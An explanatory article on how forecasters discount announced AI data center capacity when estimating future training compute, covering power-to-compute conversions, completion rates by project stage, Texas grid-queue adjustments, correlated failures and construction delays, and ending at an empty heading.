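# Discounting announced AI data center capacity when forecasting training compute

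## From an announcement to a training run: the terms and the calculation

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) discount announced capacity when they count only part of the data center capacity that companies say they will build. An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses chips specialized for training and running AI models, with the power and cooling the chips need. The amount of computation, or compute, used to train a model is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so forecasters use construction plans to estimate how large future training runs can be. But some projects never get built, others open late, and companies may use the chips in a finished building to answer users' questions instead of training models.

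Announced capacity is the power a company or developer says a data center will have, whether or not work has begun. The pipeline is all projects announced, permitted or under construction but not yet operating. A haircut is the fraction of announced capacity that a forecaster subtracts to get expected capacity.

### What companies announce

Companies announce capacity in gigawatts, chips or dollars, and sometimes in all three. In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts (GW) of Nvidia systems. OpenAI (2025) described this as "millions of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) and said that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as the capacity came into service. When asked in December how much of the 10 GW was locked in, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said, "We still haven't completed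 a definitive agreement" (Fortune, 2025).

Another 10 GW figure comes from Elon Musk, who said in November 2026 that the AI developer Anthropic would most likely want that much additional capacity from his company SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) treats the remark as a description of possible demand, since Musk gave no delivery schedule and Anthropic had announced no such agreement. SpaceX had reported 1.7 GW of compute capacity at the end of September. Signed contracts are firmer, but they can also be cancelled. Anthropic's existing agreements with SpaceX extend into 2029 and commit it to spend up to $120.5 billion, but either party may cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027.

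A forecaster of AI capability wants to know how much compute one developer can put into one training run by a given date. Calculating that from an announced capacity in gigawatts takes several conversions and discounts.

### Units of power and compute

Facility power is the total electric power that a data center can draw, including cooling and losses. A 1 GW site draws roughly as much power as a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a public database from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. IT power is the part of facility power that reaches the computing equipment. In late 2026 the 96 sites that Epoch AI covered had 19.6 GW of facility power and 15.1 GW of IT power.

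Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators unless there is evidence of a different value. At 1.4, a site with 1 GW of facility power has about 714 megawatts (MW) for its computers. The PUE that operators publish is based on average energy use over a period, and it tends to be slightly lower than peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

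A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's data, one H100e is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip's specification for 8-bit numbers. Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Memphis and the largest AI data center by compute in Epoch AI's list, has about 1.1 million H100e.

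Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train one model. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whose training took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A single H100 running at its full 8-bit rate would need about 14 months to do this. A data center with 100,000 H100e, the size of the leading ones in mid-2024, would perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if the run achieved 40% of peak performance.

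Forecasters define these units in different ways. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, converts chips to H100e by total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by 8-bit operations and notes that the choice rarely changes the result, since a chip's speed usually doubles when the bit width halves. The choice matters more for totals in FLOP, because an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate. A forecaster who takes a chip count from one source and a speed from another can therefore be wrong by a factor of two before making any judgment about construction.

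### The calculation as a product

The steps from an announcement to a training run form a product:

> training compute = announced power × completion rate × share on time ÷ peak PUE × chips per watt × performance per chip × share given to one run × utilization × duration

The completion rate is the share of announced capacity that is eventually built, however late. The share on time is the fraction of this completed capacity that is operating by the date being forecast. It depends on the slip, the time between the promised date and the date the capacity starts operating. Large sites also open in stages, so a campus that opens on schedule may have only its first building running, and companies do not always give dates for the stages. A run needs its chips from the start, so the capacity has to be operating when training begins. A 100-day run that finishes at the end of a year has to begin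 in late September, so capacity that opens in December adds almost nothing to it, even if it opens on schedule.

Dividing facility power by peak PUE gives IT power, and multiplying IT power by chips per watt gives the number of chips. Using only a chip's own power rating for this step would overestimate the number of chips, because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that the server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and that all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, so each watt of GPU power requires about 1.74 watts of IT power.

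Performance per chip is the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, and it varies enough between designs that power alone is a poor measure of compute. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any site in Epoch AI's list, at 1,037 MW, and has 818,000 H100e of compute. Colossus 2 has less power, at 946 MW, but a third more compute than New Carlisle.

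The last three factors describe how the chips are used. The share given to one run accounts for the developer's other uses of its chips, such as serving customers and running experiments. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak performance that the training run achieves. Duration is the length of the run in seconds.

The end of this product is standard. The European Commission's guidelines give model developers the formula

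> C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration, H the peak performance of each chip and U the average utilization. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. A developer knows N from its own records. An outsider looking two years ahead has to estimate it, and the rest of the long product, from announced power down to the share given to one run, is a way of estimating N.

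Because the factors multiply, a forecaster who sets three of them 20% too high ends up with an estimate 73% too high. A forecaster can also apply the same discount twice. A completion rate from a study of what had opened by the promised date already accounts for delays, so multiplying it by the share on time removes them again. Similarly, an announced figure for IT power already excludes cooling, so dividing it by peak PUE removes cooling a second time. The average power draw of a data center, which Epoch AI puts at 60–80% of capacity, does not belong in the product, because a chip that is idle for part of the day is still installed, and any idle time during a run should show up in utilization.

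### Counting sites, chips or money

The calculation begins with sites, which a forecaster can track building by building with satellite images and permits. Epoch AI does this for AI data centers, and lists a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. In practice, its coverage extends two to three years ahead. Commercial trackers use different inclusion criteria. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports 58 GW under construction in the United States and 65 GW operating, but these figures cover data centers in general, many of which hold no AI chips. Totals from different trackers are therefore not interchangeable, even though all are in gigawatts.

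Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and its estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Dean's forecast starts from chip production and doesn't use data center announcements. He projected a world stock of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, gave each of the two or three largest users 15–20% of it, and assigned about a fifth of the leading company's compute to training runs. On those assumptions, the leader would train with 3 to 4 million H100e. The approach has held up reasonably well so far. Dean expected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated cumulative sales of around 20 million.

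Spending gives a rougher count, but companies report it more regularly than chips. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, mostly for IT hardware. If the 10 GW in the OpenAI–Nvidia plan is facility power, the plan would cost about $300 billion, and Nvidia's investment would cover about a third. A forecaster can then ask who would pay the rest.

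These approaches are most useful as checks on one another. Training requires both chips and powered buildings to run them in, so the smaller of the two counts sets the limit. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all of these were installed compute, meaning chips operating in data centers. Epoch AI put the installed figure at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. Comparing the counts also shows how much compute a list of sites misses. Epoch AI compared the compute at its known sites with the total from chip sales and estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI compute in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

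Forecasters can check a conversion from power to chips against spending. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100e using the specifications of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI was likely to be renting. Press reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, combined with plausible rental prices, led to a broadly similar number. The agreement is reassuring because the two estimates used separate inputs. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips Musk's AI company owns, however, comes from its analysis of that company's data centers, so using it to confirm that analysis would be circular.

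### Errors in both directions

Announced totals are usually higher than the capacity that will operate on the promised date. Some projects are cancelled or delayed, and the same power can be counted more than once. For example, Cleanview's list of large construction starts in October 2026 includes a 461 MW project on a Michigan campus that Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI. Each of these companies can include the campus in its own plans, and so can a chip supplier. Anyone adding up company announcements needs to trace them to physical sites first.

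Other errors make the count too low. Small data centers attract little press coverage, and Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Demand for them appears to be growing. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both developers were seeking facilities of 20–30 MW while their gigawatt projects were under construction. About forty such sites make one gigawatt, and a tracker focused on huge campuses could miss most of them. Companies also enlarge projects after announcing them, and some places don't publish permits online.

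Rented capacity also matters when forecasting a single developer's compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100e that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built for its own models. An estimate of Anthropic's compute based only on sites built for Anthropic would have left it out, and an estimate for xAI that still included it would have been too high by the same amount. A uniform discount cannot correct errors of this kind, because it lowers every figure, including those that were already too low.

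### The illustrative portfolio

The following sections use an invented portfolio of 10 GW of facility power as an example, all promised for the end of 2028. Of this, 3 GW is under construction, another 3 GW has permits and contracted power but building has not begun, and the remaining 4 GW is only announced.

Real forecasts sort capacity in a similar way. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW of IT capacity to come online in the United States in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, 2026). Buildings for 22 GW were already under construction, and the other 16 GW was mostly financed, with site work in progress. The invented portfolio is less advanced, partly because its deadline is a year later and partly because it includes projects that have only been announced.

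Its three parts need separate completion rates and separate shares on time. With c for the completion rate and s for the share on time, the facility power to expect by the end of 2028 is

> expected power (GW) = 3 × c₁ × s₁ + 3 × c₂ × s₂ + 4 × c₃ × s₃

where the subscript 1 marks the capacity under construction, 2 the capacity with permits and contracted power, and 3 the capacity that is only announced.

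## How much announced capacity gets built

Developers announced most gigawatt-scale AI campuses too recently for anyone to know how many will open, so forecasters must estimate completion rates. Some apply one rate to every announcement. Others estimate a separate rate for each market, or count only projects that have reached a milestone such as the start of construction. These methods can give very different totals for the same list of projects.

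### Flat rates

In late 2024 Uptime Intelligence, the research arm of the data center advisory organization Uptime Institute, predicted that operators would eventually use only a quarter of the power announced for campuses with more than 100 MW of IT load. Its *AI infrastructure ambitions will be cut down to size* (2025) bases this figure on developers building half of the announced capacity and IT equipment using half of the power provisioned for it. The predicted completion rate is therefore one half. Uptime considers many of the proposals speculative and redundant because their developers are competing for the same large customers.

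In *Data center power*, McDonald (2026), an analyst at the asset manager Janus Henderson, reached a similar rate by looking at individual projects. He listed 259 US projects with 157.4 GW of announced capacity and expected 84.7 GW of it, or 54%, to be operating by 2030. He looked for signed grid connection agreements or equivalent commitments, verified on-site generation or municipal power contracts, and physical evidence of progress such as site work, equipment orders or permits.

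The 54% counts only capacity expected by 2030. McDonald also gives a total with no deadline, 112.1 GW, which weights each project by its probability of receiving power. That total is about 71% of the announced capacity, which is his completion rate in the formula. The 84.7 GW expected by 2030 is about 76% of the 112.1 GW, which is his share on time. Multiplying the two gives the 54%.

The percentage also depends on which list a forecaster applies it to. McDonald's 85 GW is 54% of the capacity in his ledger, but only about 10% of the total utility pipeline quoted in the financial press. By McDonald's figures, a forecaster who applied the 54% to every request utilities have received would overestimate capacity by a factor of about five.

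TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) gives another flat estimate. The firm, which sells research on the chip industry, counted more than 200 GW of announced capacity worldwide and expected over 100 GW to open in the next five years.

The firms behind these rates have a commercial interest in the question. McDonald argues that the main risk is too little capacity, not too much, and names makers of transformers, cooling systems and memory among the likely beneficiaries. An asset manager may hold shares in such companies. Uptime and TechInsights sell research, which customers would need less if they took announcements at face value. This doesn't make the rates wrong, but they are forecasts, and nobody can yet check the 2030 ones against the capacity that opens.

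### Ratios by market

A single completion rate hides large differences between countries. The consultancy Analysys Mason publishes a "hype index" for Asia–Pacific markets, which divides the announced pipeline by the new supply the firm expects to go live within five years. The inverse of the index is the expected five-year completion rate, so an index of 2 corresponds to 50% and an index of 4 to 25%.

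Analysys Mason considers a value of about 2 reasonable, because developers build large campuses in phases and often wait for a customer before starting the next one. It puts India, Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines well above 2 and expects much of the capacity announced there to remain unbuilt. Some recent projects had not broken ground almost two years after they were announced, and some developers estimated capacity from the size of the land without a technical assessment.

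The index is a useful warning against applying a US rate to Indonesia, but it isn't independent evidence of the completion rate because its denominator is Analysys Mason's own forecast. The firm also sells market studies and due diligence to data center investors, and recommends in its article that they commission detailed assessments of this kind.

### Entry rules

Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun and completion looks likely, which amounts to a 100% discount for projects that haven't started and no discount for listed sites. Some listed capacity will still stall. Microsoft, for example, paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. Some of the sites that Epoch AI leaves out will also open. These omissions matter more in longer-range forecasts, because a campus that opens in four years may not be under construction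 yet.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes the less strict test that SemiAnalysis uses. A project starts to leave the riskiest stage when its developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are also good evidence, because they require deposits. SemiAnalysis assigns early-stage projects a date of 2028 or later, whatever date the developer has announced.

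An announcement alone is weak evidence that a data center will be built. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with the first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers.

Analysts disagree about the stage at which projects fail. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that most cancellations happen at the earliest stages, and that local opposition rarely stops a large, funded project, though it can delay one by months. In *Gap Widens Between Data Center Announcements, Actual Construction*, Bubny writes that the market research firm DC Byte reports projects increasingly stalling in the middle of the pipeline. DC Byte attributes this to slow power connections, permits, grid upgrades and equipment deliveries.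 Both could be right if most stalled projects eventually open. Projects with permits and power but no construction would then have a high completion rate, but only a small share would open on time. If many of them lapse instead, the completion rate would be low. This uncertainty makes c₂ the hardest of the three rates to set.

The choice of test makes a large difference for data centers that plan to generate their own power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) used satellite images to track US projects with on-site gas generation and found that about one-fifth had started land clearing or construction. Epoch AI's rule would exclude most of the rest. McDonald expects about 30 GW of US capacity with its own power supply by 2030, whereas the IEA expects on-site gas to power 15–27 GW of data centers worldwide. McDonald's figure also includes nuclear and hybrid plants, but it still looks optimistic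 beside the IEA's.

### How the Texas grid operator discounts requests

Grid operators can compare the power customers requested in the past with the power they went on to use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, began doing this for its large-load queue after Texas passed House Bill 5066 in 2023. The law requires regulators to consider load for which a utility has not yet signed a connection agreement. ERCOT's rules then allowed a letter from a utility officer as evidence of future demand. The utilities' forecast of new data center demand for 2030 rose from 29.6 GW in the 2024 edition to 78.0 GW in the 2025 edition, mostly because of such letters.

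Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, set out how ERCOT would adjust these figures:

- ERCOT delays all new large loads by 180 days, because those due between 2022 and 2024 had entered service about 220 days late on average.
- It reduces data centers to 49.8% of the power requested, the share that data centers due in those years had drawn.
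- It reduces loads that have only an officer's letter to 55.4%, because that share of the load due in 2024 was in service by February 2025.

ERCOT applies both reductions to a data center with only an officer's letter, so it counts a 100 MW request as 27.6 MW (100 × 0.554 × 0.498). The adjustments lowered the 2030 forecast of total Texas demand from 208 GW to 138 GW, according to Ascend Analytics' *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*.

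ERCOT uses different discounts for different purposes. According to its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), state regulators approved a version for transmission planning that counts signed contracts at 100%, drops the delay, and keeps both reductions for data centers with an officer's letter, which leaves 28% of the request. To forecast its own fee income, ERCOT cautiously assumed a 365-day delay and counted only 20% of the load in officers' letters, which leaves about 10% after the data center reduction. The planning rate is higher because underestimating load may result in too few power lines, whereas overestimating it in the fee forecast would leave ERCOT short of money. A forecast of training compute that uses either rate also includes that rate's adjustment for risk.

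The rates are based on projects due between 2022 and 2024, before most gigawatt-scale AI campuses, so they may not apply to projects of that size. Projects due soon were also probably further along than those promised for 2030, so 55.4% may be too high for distant projects.

In 2026 Texas stopped using these rates for its main forecast. A preliminary forecast based on utility data put peak demand at 367.8 GW in 2032, about four times the state's record. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said he believed this overstated future load, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators a choice between applying the share of computing loads due by March 1, 2026 that had received power and using the results of Batch Zero, a one-time study of requests for 75 MW or more. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, and on June 18 the regulators agreed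 to it, replacing the flat rate with a rule for which projects to count, according to ERCOT's monthly report (2026).

In Batch Zero, ERCOT sorts requests into three groups. Base load is mature enough to receive its full allocation, studied load may receive part of what it requested, and excluded load has to wait for a later study. The evidence required for base load depends on how a project qualifies, and can include a binding contract with a builder, orders for equipment with long delivery times, a confirmed customer and financial security (ERCOT, 2026).

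In September ERCOT conditionally placed 66.4 GW in base load, 127.9 GW in studied load and 302.2 GW outside the study, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Base load was about 13% of the power requested. In June ERCOT had expected roughly 100 GW to qualify as base or studied load, but 194 GW did, so even the operator that wrote the criteria underestimated how much capacity would meet them. Projects can also be excluded without being cancelled. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) reported that 47 projects totaling 20 GW had dropped out because ERCOT had not received a model of their electrical behavior by the July deadline. The classification was still provisional in early December, and ERCOT was due to file its verification on December 10.

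### Phantom requests in the queue

In April 2026 the Texas queue held more than 410 GW of requests, and Knuhtsen and colleagues classified 311 GW of that, about three-quarters, as phantom demand. Outsiders can't check this estimate project by project because SemiAnalysis sells the data center model behind it, but ERCOT's own figures are consistent with it. ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 GW of requests that month, of which 321 GW had no studies submitted and only 5.9 GW was drawing power. A request without a study isn't necessarily phantom demand, though, because it may be for a genuine project at an early stage.

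Some phantom requests are duplicates. A developer who wants one campus can request power at several sites and build where the connection comes first, and several developers can file requests in the hope of winning the same customer. If a company is certain to build one 1 GW campus and applies at four sites, the queue lists 4 GW but only 25% of it gets built. Forecasters therefore shouldn't apply a queue's completion rate to a named campus with a customer, because a low rate is weak evidence of whether that campus will open.

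Texas has tried to make speculative requests more expensive. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controls the site. It also sets terms under which large users must reduce their consumption in an emergency. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings slowed after the law took effect. The fee is tiny compared with the cost of a data center, so the site control requirement probably filters out more speculative requests. For Batch Zero, ERCOT also requires developers to disclose substantially similar requests, which makes duplicates easier to find.

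### Capacity missing from the lists

Discounting announced capacity doesn't account for capacity missing from the list, and Epoch AI's coverage estimate suggests that a lot is missing. Coverage of 46% means that the world has about 2.2 times as much AI compute as the database shows, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.3 times.

Multiplying the capacity of planned US campuses by 2.2 would be a mistake, because the database mostly covers US sites that opened in 2024 or later, and part of the missing compute is in older buildings and other countries. Some of it is also hard to spot, since a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without any visible cooling fans outside. Batch Zero also leaves out data centers below 75 MW, but an April count by ERCOT found 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25–75 MW, with a combined 8.8 GW.

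Outsiders won't learn much more about Texas from ERCOT's 2026 audit. About 95% of the projects responded, but by December 3 only six of more than 400 had indicated they were open to publishing their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

Sites missing from a tracker also distort its completion rate. A tracker built from press releases includes too many ambitious projects from new developers and too few buildings that established companies put up without publicity, so its failure rate is higher than the industry's. Knuhtsen and colleagues make this criticism in a dispute over how much of the US capacity planned for 2026 will be late.

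A forecaster can allow for unannounced sites and later expansions by adding a separate amount of power, U, to the expected total:

> eventual power = c₁ × P₁ + c₂ × P₂ + c₃ × P₃ + U

P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the announced amounts at each stage. For large new campuses, U should be small over the next two years, because it can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data center. U can be larger for small sites and for expansions of campuses that already have land and power.

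### Completion rates for the portfolio

For the invented portfolio, take illustrative completion rates of 0.9 for capacity under construction, 0.6 for capacity with permits and contracted power, and 0.15 for capacity that is only announced. Leaving U out, the result is

> 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.15 = 2.7 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 5.1 GW

This is the power that eventually opens, before any allowance for delays. The table applies the other methods to the same 10 GW.

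| Method | Illustrative result (GW) |
|---|---|
| Uptime Intelligence, power eventually used (25%) | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI's entry rule, construction begun | 3.0 |
| Uptime Intelligence, capacity built (50%) | 5.0 |
| Completion rates by stage | 5.1 |
| McDonald, operating by the deadline (54%) | 5.4 |
| McDonald, no deadline (71%) | 7.1 |
| ERCOT's 2025 planning rule | 6.0–7.1 |

The ERCOT row includes all 6 GW that are under construction or have contracted power. The upper end adds 27.6% of the other 4 GW, on the generous assumption that a utility officer vouches for all 4 GW.

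The rates by stage give almost the same answer as Uptime's one half only because of the portfolio's mix of stages. With 1 GW under construction, 1 GW with permits and power, and 8 GW only announced, they would give 2.7 GW. With 6 GW under construction, 3 GW with permits and power, and 1 GW only announced, they would give about 7.4 GW. A flat 50% gives 5 GW in both cases. A forecaster who knows each project's stage should therefore use it, even if the rates are rough.

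The total is most sensitive to the rates with the weakest evidence. Changing c₂ by 0.2 in either direction moves it by 0.6 GW, and so does doubling c₃ from 0.15 to 0.3. An error of 0.1 in c₁ moves it by only 0.3 GW.

### Discounting unused power twice

A forecaster using Uptime's quarter could discount the same thing twice by reducing the portfolio to 5.1 GW and then halving that figure because Uptime expects IT equipment to use only half of the provisioned power. The second cut is correct if operators leave half of the space empty, since there are then fewer chips, but not if the chips are installed and rarely draw their maximum power.

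ERCOT's 49.8% mixes these causes, because it compares the power that data centers drew with the amount they had requested. The IEA notes that data centers fill with servers gradually and often request larger grid connections than they need at first. If a developer requests 1,000 MW, constructs a building for 800 MW, and installs equipment that can draw 700 MW, but the meter shows 500 MW, ERCOT's ratio would be 50%, but a forecaster of compute needs the 70% of requested capacity that was installed. Someone who starts from 50% and also discounts for empty space, or for power that installed chips don't draw, will count those reductions twice and estimate too little compute.

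Delays can also be counted twice. In calculating its 55.4% figure, ERCOT counted load due in 2024 as missing if it was not in service by February 2025, so it treated some late projects as failures. Ascend Analytics used 55.4% as a success rate and also assumed delays, which gave a forecast of 120 GW for Texas in 2030, compared with ERCOT's 138 GW. Ascend may therefore have counted at least part of the delay twice.

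### When projects fail together

An expected total of 5.1 GW can conceal a narrow or a very wide range, depending on whether projects fail for separate reasons. Take ten sites of 1 GW, each with a 50% chance of completion. The expected total is 5 GW in every case. If the sites are independent, the standard deviation is √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6 GW. If they all succeed or fail together, the total is either 10 GW or nothing, and the standard deviation is 5 GW. For n sites of 1 GW with the same completion rate p and a correlation ρ between each pair, the formula is

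> standard deviation (GW) = √( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

A correlation of only 0.2 between sites raises the standard deviation for the ten sites to 2.6 GW. Spreading the same capacity over more, smaller sites reduces this uncertainty only up to a point, because local problems average out but shared ones don't.

Texas offered an example of a shared cause in 2026. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, and ERCOT stopped approving new connections for large ones. The pause held up 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with a combined peak demand of 6.6 GW, that had finished every other step in ERCOT's process. In September Abbott also halted state environmental permits for data centers. Permitting resumed in November, but at the end of that month there was still no public sign that the grid pause was over, according to the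 National Law Review. A pause mainly affects the share of capacity built on time, but a ban could lower the completion rate of every unfinished site in the state. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a data center moratorium on taking office, KEDT reported. In June Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoriums because those imposed so far were in places with few or no data centers, which would not be true of one in Texas.

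Duplicate projects narrow the range of likely total capacity. If two 1 GW sites compete for one customer and exactly one will win, each has a 50% chance of being built, but the total is always 1 GW. Treating the sites as independent would make the range too wide, and treating them as likely to fail together would make it wider still.

The illustrative portfolio can be treated as ten 1 GW sites with the completion rates above. If the sites are independent, the standard deviation of the total built is 1.2 GW, and the chance that 3 GW or less gets built is about 9%. The spread is wider if one shared condition, such as the availability of finance, determines how many sites get built, in order from the highest completion rate to the lowest. With each site's completion rate unchanged, there is then a 15% chance that all 10 GW gets built, a 45% chance of 6 GW, a 30% chance of 3 GW, and a 10% chance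 of nothing. The expected total is still 5.1 GW, but the standard deviation rises to 2.8 GW and the chance of 3 GW or less rises to 40%.

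## How late capacity arrives

Developers cancel few of the large data centers they announce, but they open many of them late. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate was tracking 777 projects of more than 50 MW and had recorded only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media (2026). The real number is probably higher because, as Knuhtsen and colleagues note, developers often quietly withdraw a proposal before a formal vote and move the project elsewhere. Olivia Wang, who co-wrote Sightline's report, said in *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead.

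A forecast for a particular date can treat projects that open after that date the same as projects that never open. For example, capacity that opens in 2029 can't contribute to a training run in 2028.

### A slip as a haircut

A delay acts as a haircut on any dated forecast because planned capacity grows so quickly. Suppose companies plan for compute to grow by a factor of g each year from a starting amount C₀. The plan for t years from now is then C₀ × g^t. If everything opens d years late, the amount operating at that time is what companies had planned for d years earlier, C₀ × g^(t − d). Dividing this by the plan gives

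> share of planned compute operating on the planned date = g^(−d)

If planned capacity grows 3x a year, a six-month delay leaves 3^(−0.5), or 58%, of the capacity planned for any given date, even if every project eventually opens. A three-month delay leaves 76% and a one-year delay leaves 33%. The average delay of about 220 days that ERCOT found for large loads in Texas would leave 52%.

A delay calls for a larger discount on compute than on power, because compute grows faster. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months (about 2.3x a year), and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven (about 3.3x a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At those rates, a six-month delay would leave 66% of the power planned for a given date but only 55% of the compute.

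Slips vary between projects, so a forecaster who puts the average slip into the formula discounts capacity too heavily. If half of the capacity opens on time and half opens a year late, the average slip is six months. At 3x annual growth, a six-month slip gives an operating share of 58%, but the actual share is 67%, the average of 100% and 33%.

A constant delay reduces compute on every date without changing its growth rate. If delays get longer, growth also slows. For example, if planned compute grows 3x a year and delays lengthen by three months each year, actual compute would grow only about 2.3x a year.

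### The dispute over 2026

Sightline's report covered 140 projects worldwide, totaling 16 GW, that were due to open in 2026. Sightline forecast that 30–50% of them would slip to 2027 or later. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% had slipped. Wang told Latitude Media that developers had planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labor and equipment.

Only 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction, mostly in the United States. The other 11 GW had no visible construction, although data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with Sightline's forecast that 30–50% of the capacity would be delayed. Under that forecast, 8–11 GW would still open in 2026, so 3–6 GW would have to go from no visible construction to operation in about ten months. Either Sightline expected too few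 delays or it had missed some of the construction.

The press then confused these worldwide figures with Sightline's figures for the United States. On April 1, Bloomberg reported Sightline's estimate that about 12 GW was due to open there in 2026 and that about 5 GW of it was under construction. Within days, Knuhtsen and colleagues write, other outlets were claiming that developers had canceled half of the year's data centers. That claim applied the upper end of a worldwide range to the United States and replaced delays with cancellations, which Sightline had found to be rare.

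In July, the energy intelligence firm Currence published an outlook, which Patrizio (2026) covered in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. It repeated the February report's figures of 777 projects, 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction, so it neither updated nor independently confirmed them. It also reported that in 2025, besides the quarter of capacity that missed its date, another 10% of projects had quietly postponed theirs. Measured against the original dates, the slip rate for 2025 was therefore probably over a third.

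SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, found that about 40% of US sites were likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes two of them, both in Texas and both intended for OpenAI:

- In Shackelford County, a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus was due in the second half of 2026. In early April, workers had cleared six plots and only one showed signs of building work. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic.
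- In Milam County, only one building was under construction at a 1.2 GW site.

OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, the developer at Milam County, said their projects were on schedule, but construction executives reported shortages of electricians and pipe fitters.

SynMax's figure implies a fairly small discount if the late sites are only three months late. With 40% of capacity arriving three months late and growth of 3x a year, about 90% of the planned compute would be operating on the planned date. But three months is the minimum delay, and a site like Shackelford County could be much later.

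Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reject the idea that half of the year's capacity is in trouble. They think Sightline's list is skewed toward speculative projects, and say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own US sites. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that the large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that they and others lease.

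SemiAnalysis leaves early-stage projects out of its 2026 total, so its forecast could stay stable even if announced dates are wrong as often as Sightline claims. The firm also lists delays it predicted correctly, but it chose the examples itself. One of them is a prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. In June 2026 that prediction matched CoreWeave's guidance, but the actual year-end figure wasn't yet known.

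Sightline sells energy research, SynMax sells satellite analysis of the energy and shipping industries, and SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to technology companies and investors. All three benefit when customers distrust public announcements, and SemiAnalysis also benefits when they distrust cheaper trackers.

The rates also measure different things. Sightline's forecast covers projects that miss the calendar year they were due in, so it would count a data center that slips from December to January but not one that slips from March to November. SynMax uses a three-month threshold. Neither rate gives the average length of a delay, which the formula requires.

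### Build times and unrealistic dates

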